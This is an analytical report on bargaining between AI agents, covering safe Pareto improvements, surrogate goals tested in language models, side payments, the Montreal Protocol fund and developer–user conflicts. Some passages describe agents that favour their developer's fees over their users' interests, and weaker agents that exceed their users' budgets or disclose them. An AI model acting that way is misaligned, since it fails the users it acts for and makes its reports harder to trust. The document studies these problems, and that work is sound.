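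Both firms can gain by selling a security to an outsider beforehand. They always use scheme 1, which yields 5 in total, and arrange payments so that each ends up with its payoff from the token game. The holder of the security gets whatever is left over: 5 if the firms' choices in the token game don't match, 1 if both chose scheme 2, and nothing if both chose scheme 1.

A buyer who expects the random equilibrium would value it at 3. If the firms share that price equally, their averages rise from 1.33 and 0.67 to 2.83 and 2.17. But the method doesn't require an equal division, so the firms could argue about that too. The buyer must also have no influence on play, and the firms must learn nothing about each other from the price.

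Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs to see how often such disputes arise. Plain token games offered a safe improvement in 9% of them, and token games with payments did so in 46%. In about 70% of the games that payments could improve, only one player could gain.

When both players could gain, they often preferred different improvements. They did so in 39% of these cases with plain token games and 63% with payments. The figure was only about 3% when the players gave their representatives new goals instead, but that method worked in just 6% of all the games. The methods that produce improvements most often also seem to create more disagreement over which improvement to choose. The games had random payoffs, unlike real negotiations, so the percentages are mainly useful for comparing the methods.

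### Surrogate goals in language models

One way to give a representative new goals is to add a surrogate goal, which draws threats away from what the principal cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can adopt one. In one of its 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead.

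An agent with the surrogate goal should give in equally often whether the company threatens to spread rumours or to burn its money. The company is then just as likely to get its way, but the owner suffers no harm if the agent refuses and the company burns the money. If the agent minds the burning slightly more than the rumours, the company has a reason to prefer the harmless threat.

Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly, but using three separate prompts worked much better. The first prompt asks whether the message contains a surrogate threat, the second translates it into the ordinary threat, and the third asks for a response to the translation without revealing that the original threat was harmless. Fine-tuning made responses to surrogate threats match responses to ordinary threats about as well as the three prompts did, but it had more side effects. In situations without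 threats, the model's choices about preventing money from being burned changed by about 9% with fine-tuning, compared with at most 1% to 5% with the three prompts.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now far out of date. The threats were also fixed in advance, so no opponent could respond to a surrogate goal by demanding more. The experiment shows that developers can build this behaviour, but it doesn't test whether bargaining power stays the same.

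### Commitments that rule improvements out

An agent can make a safe improvement impossible by committing too early. If it has irrevocably promised to carry out a threat whatever happens, it can't later replace the threat with something harmless. A sensible safety rule can have the same effect. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a conflict left no humans to ask, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal unless the rule made an exception for that case.

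The order of decisions may also matter. If an agent adopts a surrogate goal first, whoever sets its demands afterwards cares about the threats those demands provoke. If the demands come first, the people setting them know that a later surrogate goal will protect them, so they can ask for more.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that rule out safe improvements, overlook such improvements when they would clearly help, or reason badly about them. It plans to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow and next steps. So far, the agenda reports only anecdotally, without figures, that current models mostly reason poorly about these improvements, even when given a lot of background material, though they can help with some of the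 research.

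## Side payments for an efficient but lopsided standard

No safe improvement can move the two firms from scheme 2 to scheme 1, because firm B would lose 1. But firm A would gain 2, so it can afford to pay B for its loss.

### How much would A have to pay?

Suppose the payoffs are in money and both firms value every dollar equally. Economists then call utility transferable, because whatever one firm gives up reaches the other in full. If A pays B an amount t each time they use scheme 1, A gets 4 − t and B gets 1 + t. A prefers this to scheme 2 if t is below 2, and B prefers it if t is above 1. A payment of 1.5 gives each firm 2.5.

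Payments also remove much of the disagreement among fairness rules. The firms can now divide a total of 5 however they like, and with a fallback of (0, 0) the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all give (2.5, 2.5). Any payment satisfies the utilitarian rule, since the total is always 5. The payment still depends on what the firms would get without a deal. If they would otherwise flip a fair coin at every meeting, averaging 3 for A and 1.5 for B, A would pay at most 1 and B would accept anything above 0.5.

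Taxes and legal fees, for example, may use up part of the payment. Or A may pay with a design change that hurts A more than it helps B. Concessions like this prolong disputes in Simcoe's model of standards committees. If A gives up t and B receives only a fraction f of it, B needs ft to be above 1 and A needs t to be below 2. No payment satisfies both once f falls to one half. At f = 0.6 a deal is still possible, but A has to give up at least 1.67.

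Money cannot make up for every loss. Medema (2020) gives the example of divorce, where a spouse who wants to leave may have no way to compensate the other for seeing less of their children. A developer that objects to a scheme because of its effect on privacy or safety may be equally hard to compensate.

### Coase's argument and its limits

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) gave the classic argument that parties will work out such payments themselves. In his example, a cattle-raiser has to pay for the crops his animals trample on a neighbouring farmer's land. The farmer makes $2 from a piece of land on which the cattle do $3 of damage. The cattle-raiser would pay up to $3 for the farmer to leave it unplanted, and the farmer would accept anything above $2, so both can gain from a deal.

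Coase also argued that the law on damages does not affect the size of the herd. Suppose a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping the steer costs $3 in damages. If not, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have it removed, so keeping it means turning down $3. The cost to the cattle-raiser is the same either way, so the law changes only who ends up richer.

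The same reasoning applies to the two firms. If A has the right to choose the scheme, it chooses scheme 1, and B cannot pay A enough to switch because scheme 2 is worth only 1 more to B and 2 less to A. If B has the right to choose, A pays B between 1 and 2 to use scheme 1. They use scheme 1 in both cases, but B gets 1 in the first and between 2 and 3 in the second. So Coase's argument predicts which scheme the firms use but not how they split the gains, which depends on who holds the right and, in Coase's words, on the parties' "shrewdness" as bargainers. AI developers have no such right over each other's agents, so they may first have to argue about who should pay whom.

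Coase assumed that negotiating costs nothing. He conceded that a cattle-raiser might enlarge the herd just to be paid to reduce it, but thought this would not affect the final outcome. Medema quotes the economist Stanislaw Wellisz, who joked that the analysis "opens up magnificent business prospects" for anyone who can annoy someone else enough. Such extortion is inefficient only if it uses up resources, as when a developer wastes its engineers' time building a rival scheme just to be paid to drop it.

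Private information is a more serious problem because exaggerated claims can prevent a profitable deal, as with Kalai and Kalai's manufacturer and distributor. Medema concludes that Coase's result requires everyone to know everyone else's preferences. Medema also cites a proof by McKelvey and Page that, when two parties have private information, even the best equilibrium is biased towards whoever holds the right. For example, pollution is too high if polluters hold the right and too low if their victims do. If B had the right to choose, the firms would therefore stay with scheme 2 too often.

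### When offers of payment backfire

Programs that read each other's code could reduce the information problem, but another would remain. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) assumed that players know all the payoffs and can make binding contracts for free. In their model, players simultaneously announce what they will pay each other for each combination of actions, then play the game with payoffs adjusted for these promises.

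In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the players could make cooperation stable by each promising the other slightly more than 2 for cooperating. But either player can do better. A, for example, can cancel B's promise by promising to return the money, and offer B slightly more than 1 for cooperating. A then defects, B cooperates because that now pays slightly more than defecting, and A gets almost 4 instead of 3.

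Jackson and Wilkie define a player's "solo" payoff as the most it could secure if it were the only player able to make offers. In a two-player game, an outcome can be stable only if it gives both players at least their solo payoffs. Here each solo payoff is at least 4 and no outcome totals more than 6, so no outcome can give both players theirs. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 4 instead of 5, each solo payoff would be 3 and mutual cooperation would be stable.

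The two-scheme game fails the same test. A could promise B a large sum if A ever used scheme 2, much like the house buyer's bet in Schelling's example. B would then adopt scheme 1, and A would get 4 without paying anything. B could secure 2 in the same way, so the solo payoffs add up to 6, which exceeds the largest possible total of 5. Even scheme 1 with a payment of 1.5 is therefore unstable, because A would rather withdraw its offer and bind itself to scheme 1. In any equilibrium, at least one firm would have to randomise.

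Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser largely avoid this problem because only the cattle-raiser harms the other. Jackson and Wilkie show that payments lead to the efficient outcome when only one party's actions affect the other.

A third player also helps. Suppose A promises to pay a large sum M to B and another M to a third player if A breaks a commitment. B can no longer cheaply release A from the commitment, because B would have to promise A 2M and would receive only M. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, every equilibrium of the original game survives. The third player can be an escrow agent that holds deposits, but it must be independent, since it and B together could undo A's commitment. For the two firms, adding a third player makes both (4, 1) and (2, 2) stable again, so they must again choose between the schemes.

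Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find almost the reverse pattern when parties negotiate contracts instead of making one-sided offers. Two parties always reach an efficient outcome, but larger groups may not if participation is voluntary, because some parties stay out and still benefit from the others' agreement. For example, if A paid B to give up an incompatible scheme, a third developer could benefit from the larger market without contributing.

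### Paying in small steps

Another remedy is to limit how much a player can promise at once. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, propose a procedure that the two firms could use as follows:

1. Each firm may promise to pay up to a small limit, say 0.1, for each possible outcome.
2. The promises become public and binding.
3. If both firms agree, they hold another round. If either refuses, they play the game with the promises made so far.

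A can then add 0.1 to its payment for scheme 1 in each of 15 rounds. If either firm departs from this plan, the increases stop and both firms use scheme 2. A single promise of 0.1 is too small to draw a firm away from scheme 2, because a firm that abandons it alone loses about 2. A therefore has no reason to try for 4, since it would get 2 instead of 2.5.

Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some special cases, such a procedure can support any division of the largest total that leaves everyone better off than in an equilibrium of the original game. The same steps could therefore end at a payment of 1.1 or 1.9. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that players may disagree about which division to choose and suggest a default, such as splitting the surplus equally, but the firms would then have to agree on the default.

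Programs that read each other can combine the offer and the response in one text:

1. Each program contains the proposed terms, which are scheme 1 and a payment of 1.5.
2. Each checks that the other contains the same terms and will follow them.
3. If so, both use scheme 1, and an escrow service releases 1.5 from A's deposit to B.
4. If not, the program uses scheme 2.

If A withdraws its offer and insists on scheme 1, B's program uses scheme 2 and A gets nothing. The firms no longer need to build up the payment in small steps, but any amount between 1 and 2 is still stable. If the programs used the harshest possible punishments instead of scheme 2, the folk theorem would allow payments of up to about 2.67.

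### Patent licences

Payments over a technical standard often go to the company whose design won. A standard-essential patent covers technology that every product following the standard has to use. If A held one on scheme 1, it could charge B almost 1 per meeting once B had adopted the scheme, because B would get nothing by leaving. Many standards bodies therefore ask patent owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. This promise limits how much more the losing side can lose, but doesn't compensate that side.

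A promise to charge a "reasonable" royalty does not specify the amount, however. In 2010 Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of products such as the Xbox for its Wi-Fi patents, and another 2.25% for its video compression patents. On a $200 console, that would be $4.50 for each set. In 2013 a US federal judge set the rates at about 3.5 cents per unit for the Wi-Fi patents and 0.6 cents for the video patents. The promise protected Microsoft from a very large bill, but only after years in court.

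### The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The Multilateral Fund is much closer to a payment from A to B. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. China and India refused to join unless industrialised countries paid the added costs. Their refusal mattered because, although they used only a small fraction of the chemicals, they had 35% of the world's population and fast-growing demand (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*).

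Governments agreed to create the fund in London in 1990, and neither country had signed the treaty before then, according to GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*. At a meeting in June 1991, China announced that it would join the treaty, and governments raised the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991).

Richer countries pay into the fund according to the United Nations' scale of contributions. The treaty text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* commits the fund to meeting "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, such as the extra cost of converting a factory to a substitute chemical. The Secretariat's rules on these costs also take savings into account. In the two-scheme game, covering B's net extra cost would mean paying B exactly 1, which gives (3, 2). B is no better off than under scheme 2, and A keeps the entire gain.

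Under such a rule, any cost that the payers overlook leaves the recipient worse off. The Indian organisation Development Alternatives made this complaint in 1997 in *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*. It put India's net costs at about $1.6 billion, while the fund had approved some $24 million over four years.

According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors pledged $5.14 billion between 1991 and 2025, and the fund paid out $3.90 billion. The fund has supported projects in 144 countries and reports the phase-out of 510,094 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by how much they damage ozone. It paid out about $7,600 per weighted tonne, though it also pays for cuts in other gases.

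Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The fund wasn't the only reason, since the treaty also threatened outsiders with trade sanctions. Pfluger considers the payments the main reason that China and India joined, but thinks India also wanted to avoid the sanctions. A threat reduces the payment needed to win consent. If B faced a penalty of 0.5 for refusing scheme 1, A could win its consent by paying just over 0.5 instead of just over 1.

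The donors also renegotiate their contributions every three years. During the talks for 2027–2029, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the treaty's technical panel estimated the fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion. In November 2026 governments settled on $695 million, of which $335 million was unspent money from earlier years. The total is at most 57% of the panel's estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate. The previous round had raised just under $1 billion, according to IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. A developer that adopts a scheme in return for future payments similarly risks those payments being renegotiated and falling short.

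Compensation can also take the form of control, such as the seats newcomers received on the Universal Commerce Protocol's Tech Council. Such concessions may help win companies over, but their value is harder to measure than a payment's.

### Holding out, broken promises and cartels

An offer of payment gives B a reason to hold out for more. Suppose A insists on paying 1.1 and B insists on getting 1.9. In the war of attrition with a discount rate of 10%, they would take a little under two years on average to settle and lose 16% of the value. Without payments, they would take five years and lose a third, because each firm would have more to gain by winning.

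Promising every firm the same terms can make A a tougher negotiator. Suppose ten firms like B each get 1.5 per meeting and one demands 1.9. If A can treat them differently, it will give in, because paying 0.4 more is better than falling back to scheme 2 with that firm and losing 0.5. If A has promised all ten the same terms, giving in would mean paying 4 more in total, so it refuses.

A recipient can also try to enlarge the problem it is being paid to solve, as Coase's cattle-raiser might. According to India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money*, the head of the Multilateral Fund's secretariat accused India in 1993 of "dual-charging" by asking for money to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals while increasing production. Developers could reduce this temptation by basing payments on each company's position before the talks began.

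Promises that no court will enforce are less of a problem when the firms meet often. Suppose A pays 1.5 after each meeting, and B's program switches permanently to scheme 2 if a payment doesn't arrive. By skipping a payment, A saves 1.5 but loses 0.5 at every later meeting, so it does better to pay if it expects more than three further meetings. Paying for 100 meetings in advance would be riskier, because B could take the 150 and then release an agent that uses scheme 2.

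Competition law is a more serious obstacle, since payments between rivals can support a cartel. Jackson and Wilkie analyse two firms that sell the same product, where the firm with the lower price gets all the customers. Competition would normally drive their profits to zero. But if each firm promises to pay its rival half of the monopoly profit if it undercuts the monopoly price, neither gains by undercutting, and their customers pay the higher price. A payment for adopting a scheme could hide a similar deal, especially if the scheme affects which prices agents accept. Developers could publish the payments and link them to documented adoption costs, but this would not make an agreement to fix prices legal.

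Even a lawful payment may not reach the people who bear the loss. Suppose B's payoffs under the two schemes go to its users, while A's payment of 1.5 goes to B's developer. The developer is then paid to accept a scheme that gives its users 1 instead of the 2 they would get under scheme 2. If A paid for each deal separately, B's developer could pass the money on to users as a discount, but it could also keep it.

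## When developers and users want different schemes

A developer that accepts payment for a scheme its users dislike keeps the money while its users bear the loss. This can happen because the two sides of every deal between agents divide the surplus, and then the developer and user on each side divide their agent's share. Fairness rules usually cover only the division between the sides.

Suppose a developer can build either of two schemes into its user's agent.

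| | Scheme X | Scheme Y |
|---|---|---|
| Gain for the agent's side | 4 | 3 |
| Developer's fee | 1 | 1.5 |
| User keeps | 3 | 1.5 |

Scheme Y brings in 1 less in total, but the developer prefers it because its fee is 0.5 higher. The user's share falls from 3 to 1.5.

Both would do better if the developer used scheme X and charged 2, because each would get 2 instead of the 1.5 they each get from Y. Any fee between 1.5 and 2.5 would leave both better off than Y does. But the user would have to trust the developer to keep using X after raising its fee, and would have to know that both schemes exist and how much each brings in, which most shoppers won't.

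The form of the developer's fee therefore matters as much as its size. A developer that always took a quarter of its side's gain would earn 1 from X and 0.75 from Y, so it would choose X without any bargaining.

### Where the conflicts come from

Many fees don't rise with what the agent wins. Suppose an agent can accept a gain of 2 now or hold out for 3 with an 80% chance of success, and the developer earns 0.5 for each completed deal. The user nets 1.5 if the agent accepts and 2 on average if it holds out. But holding out lowers the developer's average fee from 0.5 to 0.4, so the developer wants an agent that settles quickly.

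The other side, such as a shop, may also pay the developer to adopt a scheme or for a better place in the agent's recommendations. The developer then has a reason to favour the shop, even if the shopper also pays the developer a fee.

The value of data and lock-in is harder to estimate. If a scheme sends every offer through the developer's servers, the developer can see what its users are willing to pay. Tying a scheme to the developer's payment accounts makes it harder for users to leave. If leaving is as bad for a user as losing 1 per deal, the developer can charge almost 1 more per deal than an equally good rival before the user has a reason to switch.

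A developer that supplies agents to both sides has a further conflict, because the fees it charges each side can determine which scheme it prefers, and so which users get the better terms. In the two-scheme game, if it takes the same percentage of everyone's gains, it earns more from scheme 1, which has the larger total. If it takes 20% of A's gains and 50% of B's, it earns 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 from scheme 1 and 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 from scheme 2, so it prefers scheme 2.

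### Failing the user and failing to cooperate

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood separate two ways delegation can go wrong. In their model, each principal leaves all decisions to its own agent, and each outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals. A control problem occurs when an agent fails to act on its principal's preferences, and a cooperation problem occurs when the agents fail to work well together. Cooperation problems can occur even if every agent acts perfectly on its principal's preferences.

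In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beach road, but if both choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Each car scores more on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3. They would average 4 if one took the beach road, so this is a cooperation problem. If one passenger wanted the beach road, there is also a control problem.

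An agent that uses scheme Y because its developer earns more from it has a control problem, even if it cooperates perfectly with the other agent. Making agents more cooperative won't stop a developer from choosing Y. Two loyal agents that insist on different schemes have a cooperation problem, which making them more loyal won't solve.

Sourbut and colleagues also measure how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. Suppose an agent has its developer's preferences. If X and Y are the only possible outcomes, its alignment with the user is 0. Adding a no-deal outcome, which the developer and user both dislike, raises the measure to about 0.58 with the scaling from Sourbut and colleagues' experiments. An auditor could therefore find fairly good alignment overall and miss that the agent sides with its developer on the one choice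 the developer and user dispute.

Even with perfect agents, the division of gains between developers and users would remain open. Sourbut and colleagues prove that if every agent shares its principal's preferences and the agents are fully capable, both individually and as a group, the outcome is efficient for the principals but may not maximise their total payoff. The agents maximise the sum of their own payoffs, which may weight the principals differently than the sum of the principals' payoffs does. A developer that sets those weights can change how the gains are divided even if every agent is loyal to its user.

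The model assumes one agent for each principal and doesn't include the developer as a separate party. It can identify an agent that favours its developer but doesn't explain why the developer built it that way. It also doesn't cover cases where one developer serves both sides.

### What users lose with a weaker agent

A loyal agent can also cost its user money by bargaining badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee got a $100 budget and an agent, and the agents traded on Slack without consulting anyone.

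Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants honoured the 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, that the agents made in one of the all-Opus runs.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

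The participants barely noticed the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. But if people can't reliably tell which of two sets of deals is better when they see both, they are unlikely to notice a worse scheme when they see only one.

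Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction. The volunteers were colleagues trading for small sums, so the results might differ for strangers or companies. The experiment varied the agents' skill rather than their loyalty, but it is still relevant to loyalty because a developer can save money by giving users a cheaper model, and these users would probably not have noticed.

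Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine older models negotiate over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, with five budgets for the buyer. To measure what a weak agent costs, they used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones, and compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing.

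Weak buyers paid about 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did when facing the same strong seller. Weak sellers received 7% to 14% less than a strong seller did when facing the same strong buyer. The products included property, which raised the average price to about $1.4 million, so 2% of that price was nearly $30,000. Sellers still had to cover the wholesale cost, so their profit must have fallen by a larger percentage than their revenue.

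Some agents also broke their users' instructions. The smallest Qwen model in the main comparison exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 3% or less for the stronger models. Some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they could spend.

The problem persists with newer models. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models. More capable agents increased the total gain but also took more from weaker counterparts. For example, if a more capable agent raised the total from 10 to 12 but took 7.5, its counterpart would get 4.5 instead of 5. Giving a model more computation for reasoning did not reliably improve its results.

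It is less clear which kinds of negotiation protect the weaker side. Zhang and colleagues found that bargaining over a treaty was more robust to differences in capability than dividing items or funding shared projects. But an undergraduate thesis version, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), found the strongest signs of exploitation in dividing items and in negotiating diplomatic accords. In both cases, it measured exploitation by comparing the results with the Nash bargaining solution.

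### Would a fixed fairness rule protect them?

If both agents must accept the outcome a fairness rule computes, neither can win a larger share by haggling better. Suppose the bike's seller would accept anything above $30 and the buyer would pay up to $80. A rule that splits the difference sets the price at $55, whichever models the buyer and seller use.

A rule would also save time. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared language models with ideally rational bargainers in simulated supply chains. The models reached a deal in 99% of cases and achieved 95% of the possible surplus, but they took about three rounds on average, while the rational bargainers took 1.25. After losses from delay, the models kept only 66% of the surplus, compared with 96% for the rational bargainers. Agents that computed the terms immediately could avoid much of this loss, and their users would share the saving.

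The rule protects the weaker side only if its inputs are reliable, since a more capable agent could still win by making more convincing false claims. There is a hint of this in Project Deal, where aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their goods, almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Some of them may have had better goods, though.

Developers of the strongest agents may not want a rule that gives everyone the same terms, because if their users pay extra for better deals, the rule removes part of what they sell. They could still compete on finding trading partners, spotting good matches and understanding what users want, all of which increase the surplus, but they would gain less from building agents that take surplus from someone else.

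### Whose agent is it?

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been arguing in court about whom a shopping agent acts for. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity then declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it.

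Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Perplexity responded that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). In March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, but the appeals court put that order on hold.

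On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the order. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the page, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing the site. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

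On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity's assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). In its August opinion, the court had warned that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice".

Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). New evidence about how the assistant works could matter a lot because the August ruling depended on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's directly.

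The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon's store from the agent. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the pages Amazon personalises for them. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

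*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a larger fight over who will control the customer relationship. Amazon and Meta each say they are protecting shoppers, and each would also gain commercially by controlling how people shop. A shop has good reasons to refuse an agent that hides its identity or handles passwords carelessly, but if it can refuse any agent, it can also keep out those that ignore its advertisements.

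The August ruling decides who counts as accessing a website under two anti-hacking laws, so Perplexity could comply with it and still choose a scheme that costs its users money. The ruling may also leave users with more of the legal risk. The court said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users, and the law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. A developer that earns money from each purchase may therefore want its agent to access a shop's website even when the user would be safer if it didn't.

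### Loyalty, disclosure, choice and votes

The law has traditionally imposed a duty of loyalty on human agents. A broker has to put the client's interests first, and under English and American law an agent who takes a secret commission generally has to hand it over to the client. A similar duty would forbid the developer in the first example from choosing scheme Y for its higher fee. It could still allow high fees, since the developer and the user both do better under scheme X with an openly agreed fee of 2 than under Y.

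It is hard to say what loyalty requires when the other side has a loyal agent too. If courts judged each deal separately, firm A's developer might have to insist on scheme 1 and firm B's on scheme 2, and their users would get nothing. A fairness rule sometimes gives a user less than a tougher agent could have won, but fewer deals fail. A workable duty would therefore apply when the developer adopts a scheme, and require it to choose one that serves its users well across all the deals they can expect.

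A developer with agents on both sides can't promise each user the best possible terms. It could promise to apply a fairness rule it published before either user signed up, and to take no payment that depends on which user does better.

Disclosure is easier to require. Developers could publish which schemes their agents use, who pays them, and how much they earn under each scheme. Project Deal suggests that individual users would learn little from their own deals. Researchers found a difference of $2 to $3 per item only by comparing 782 transactions, including many sales of the same goods by different agents. Disclosure would probably help more if independent testers could run such comparisons and publish a simple score.

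Users could also choose the scheme themselves, but a user may gain nothing by switching alone. If everyone else uses scheme 1, a user in B's position who selects scheme 2 gets 0 instead of 1. Choosing helps only if the other side's agents accept several schemes, and many users will keep the default anyway.

Giving users seats in standards bodies would address this problem before the developers settle the options and defaults. Even one seat could matter on the Universal Commerce Protocol's Tech Council, where Google and Shopify hold half the votes. Adding a user representative would give the other members nine votes out of seventeen. If they all agreed, they could pass a change without Google's or Shopify's support, subject to the Governing Council's veto.

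It is also unclear who would represent the users. They include both shoppers, who want low prices, and small merchants, who want high ones. A consumer group may have little to offer in return for the companies' votes, as Simcoe suggested about university authors at the IETF. If users got a veto, their objections could prolong the negotiations, just as companies' objections do.

### Does competition already protect users?

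Developers can reasonably reply that they need users. If one developer chooses scheme Y and leaves its users with 1.5, a rival that wants those customers can offer scheme X and leave them with 3, even if it doesn't care about fairness. Switching from one shopping agent to another may take a few minutes. Rules about loyalty and disclosure, however, cost money to follow, and large companies can afford this more easily than the new rivals that might offer users better terms.

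This reply is persuasive about fees that users can see but much weaker about schemes, because people will not leave a developer over a loss they haven't noticed. When a worse deal looks as fair as a better one, a developer can attract more users by spending on a pleasant interface than by winning them another $2 per purchase. Independent test results would make competition more effective, so disclosure can support competition as well as compensate for its failures.

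The rival also needs trading partners. Suppose every shop accepts scheme Y, but only a fraction q accepts scheme X. A user whose agent supports only X gets 3q on average, which is more than the 1.5 from Y only if more than half of the shops accept X. An agent that supports both schemes gets 3q + 1.5(1 − q), which is more than 1.5 if even one shop accepts X. Competition therefore works much better when agents can support several schemes and shops can't exclude an agent just for bargaining harder.

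Even perfect competition for users would mainly improve how developers and users on each side divide their gains. Shoppers would choose the agents that got them the lowest prices, and merchants the agents that got them the highest. Developers on each side would then have more reason to commit to the scheme their own users preferred, and mismatches between schemes could become more common. Users might get almost everything their agents won, but their agents would fail to reach a deal more often.
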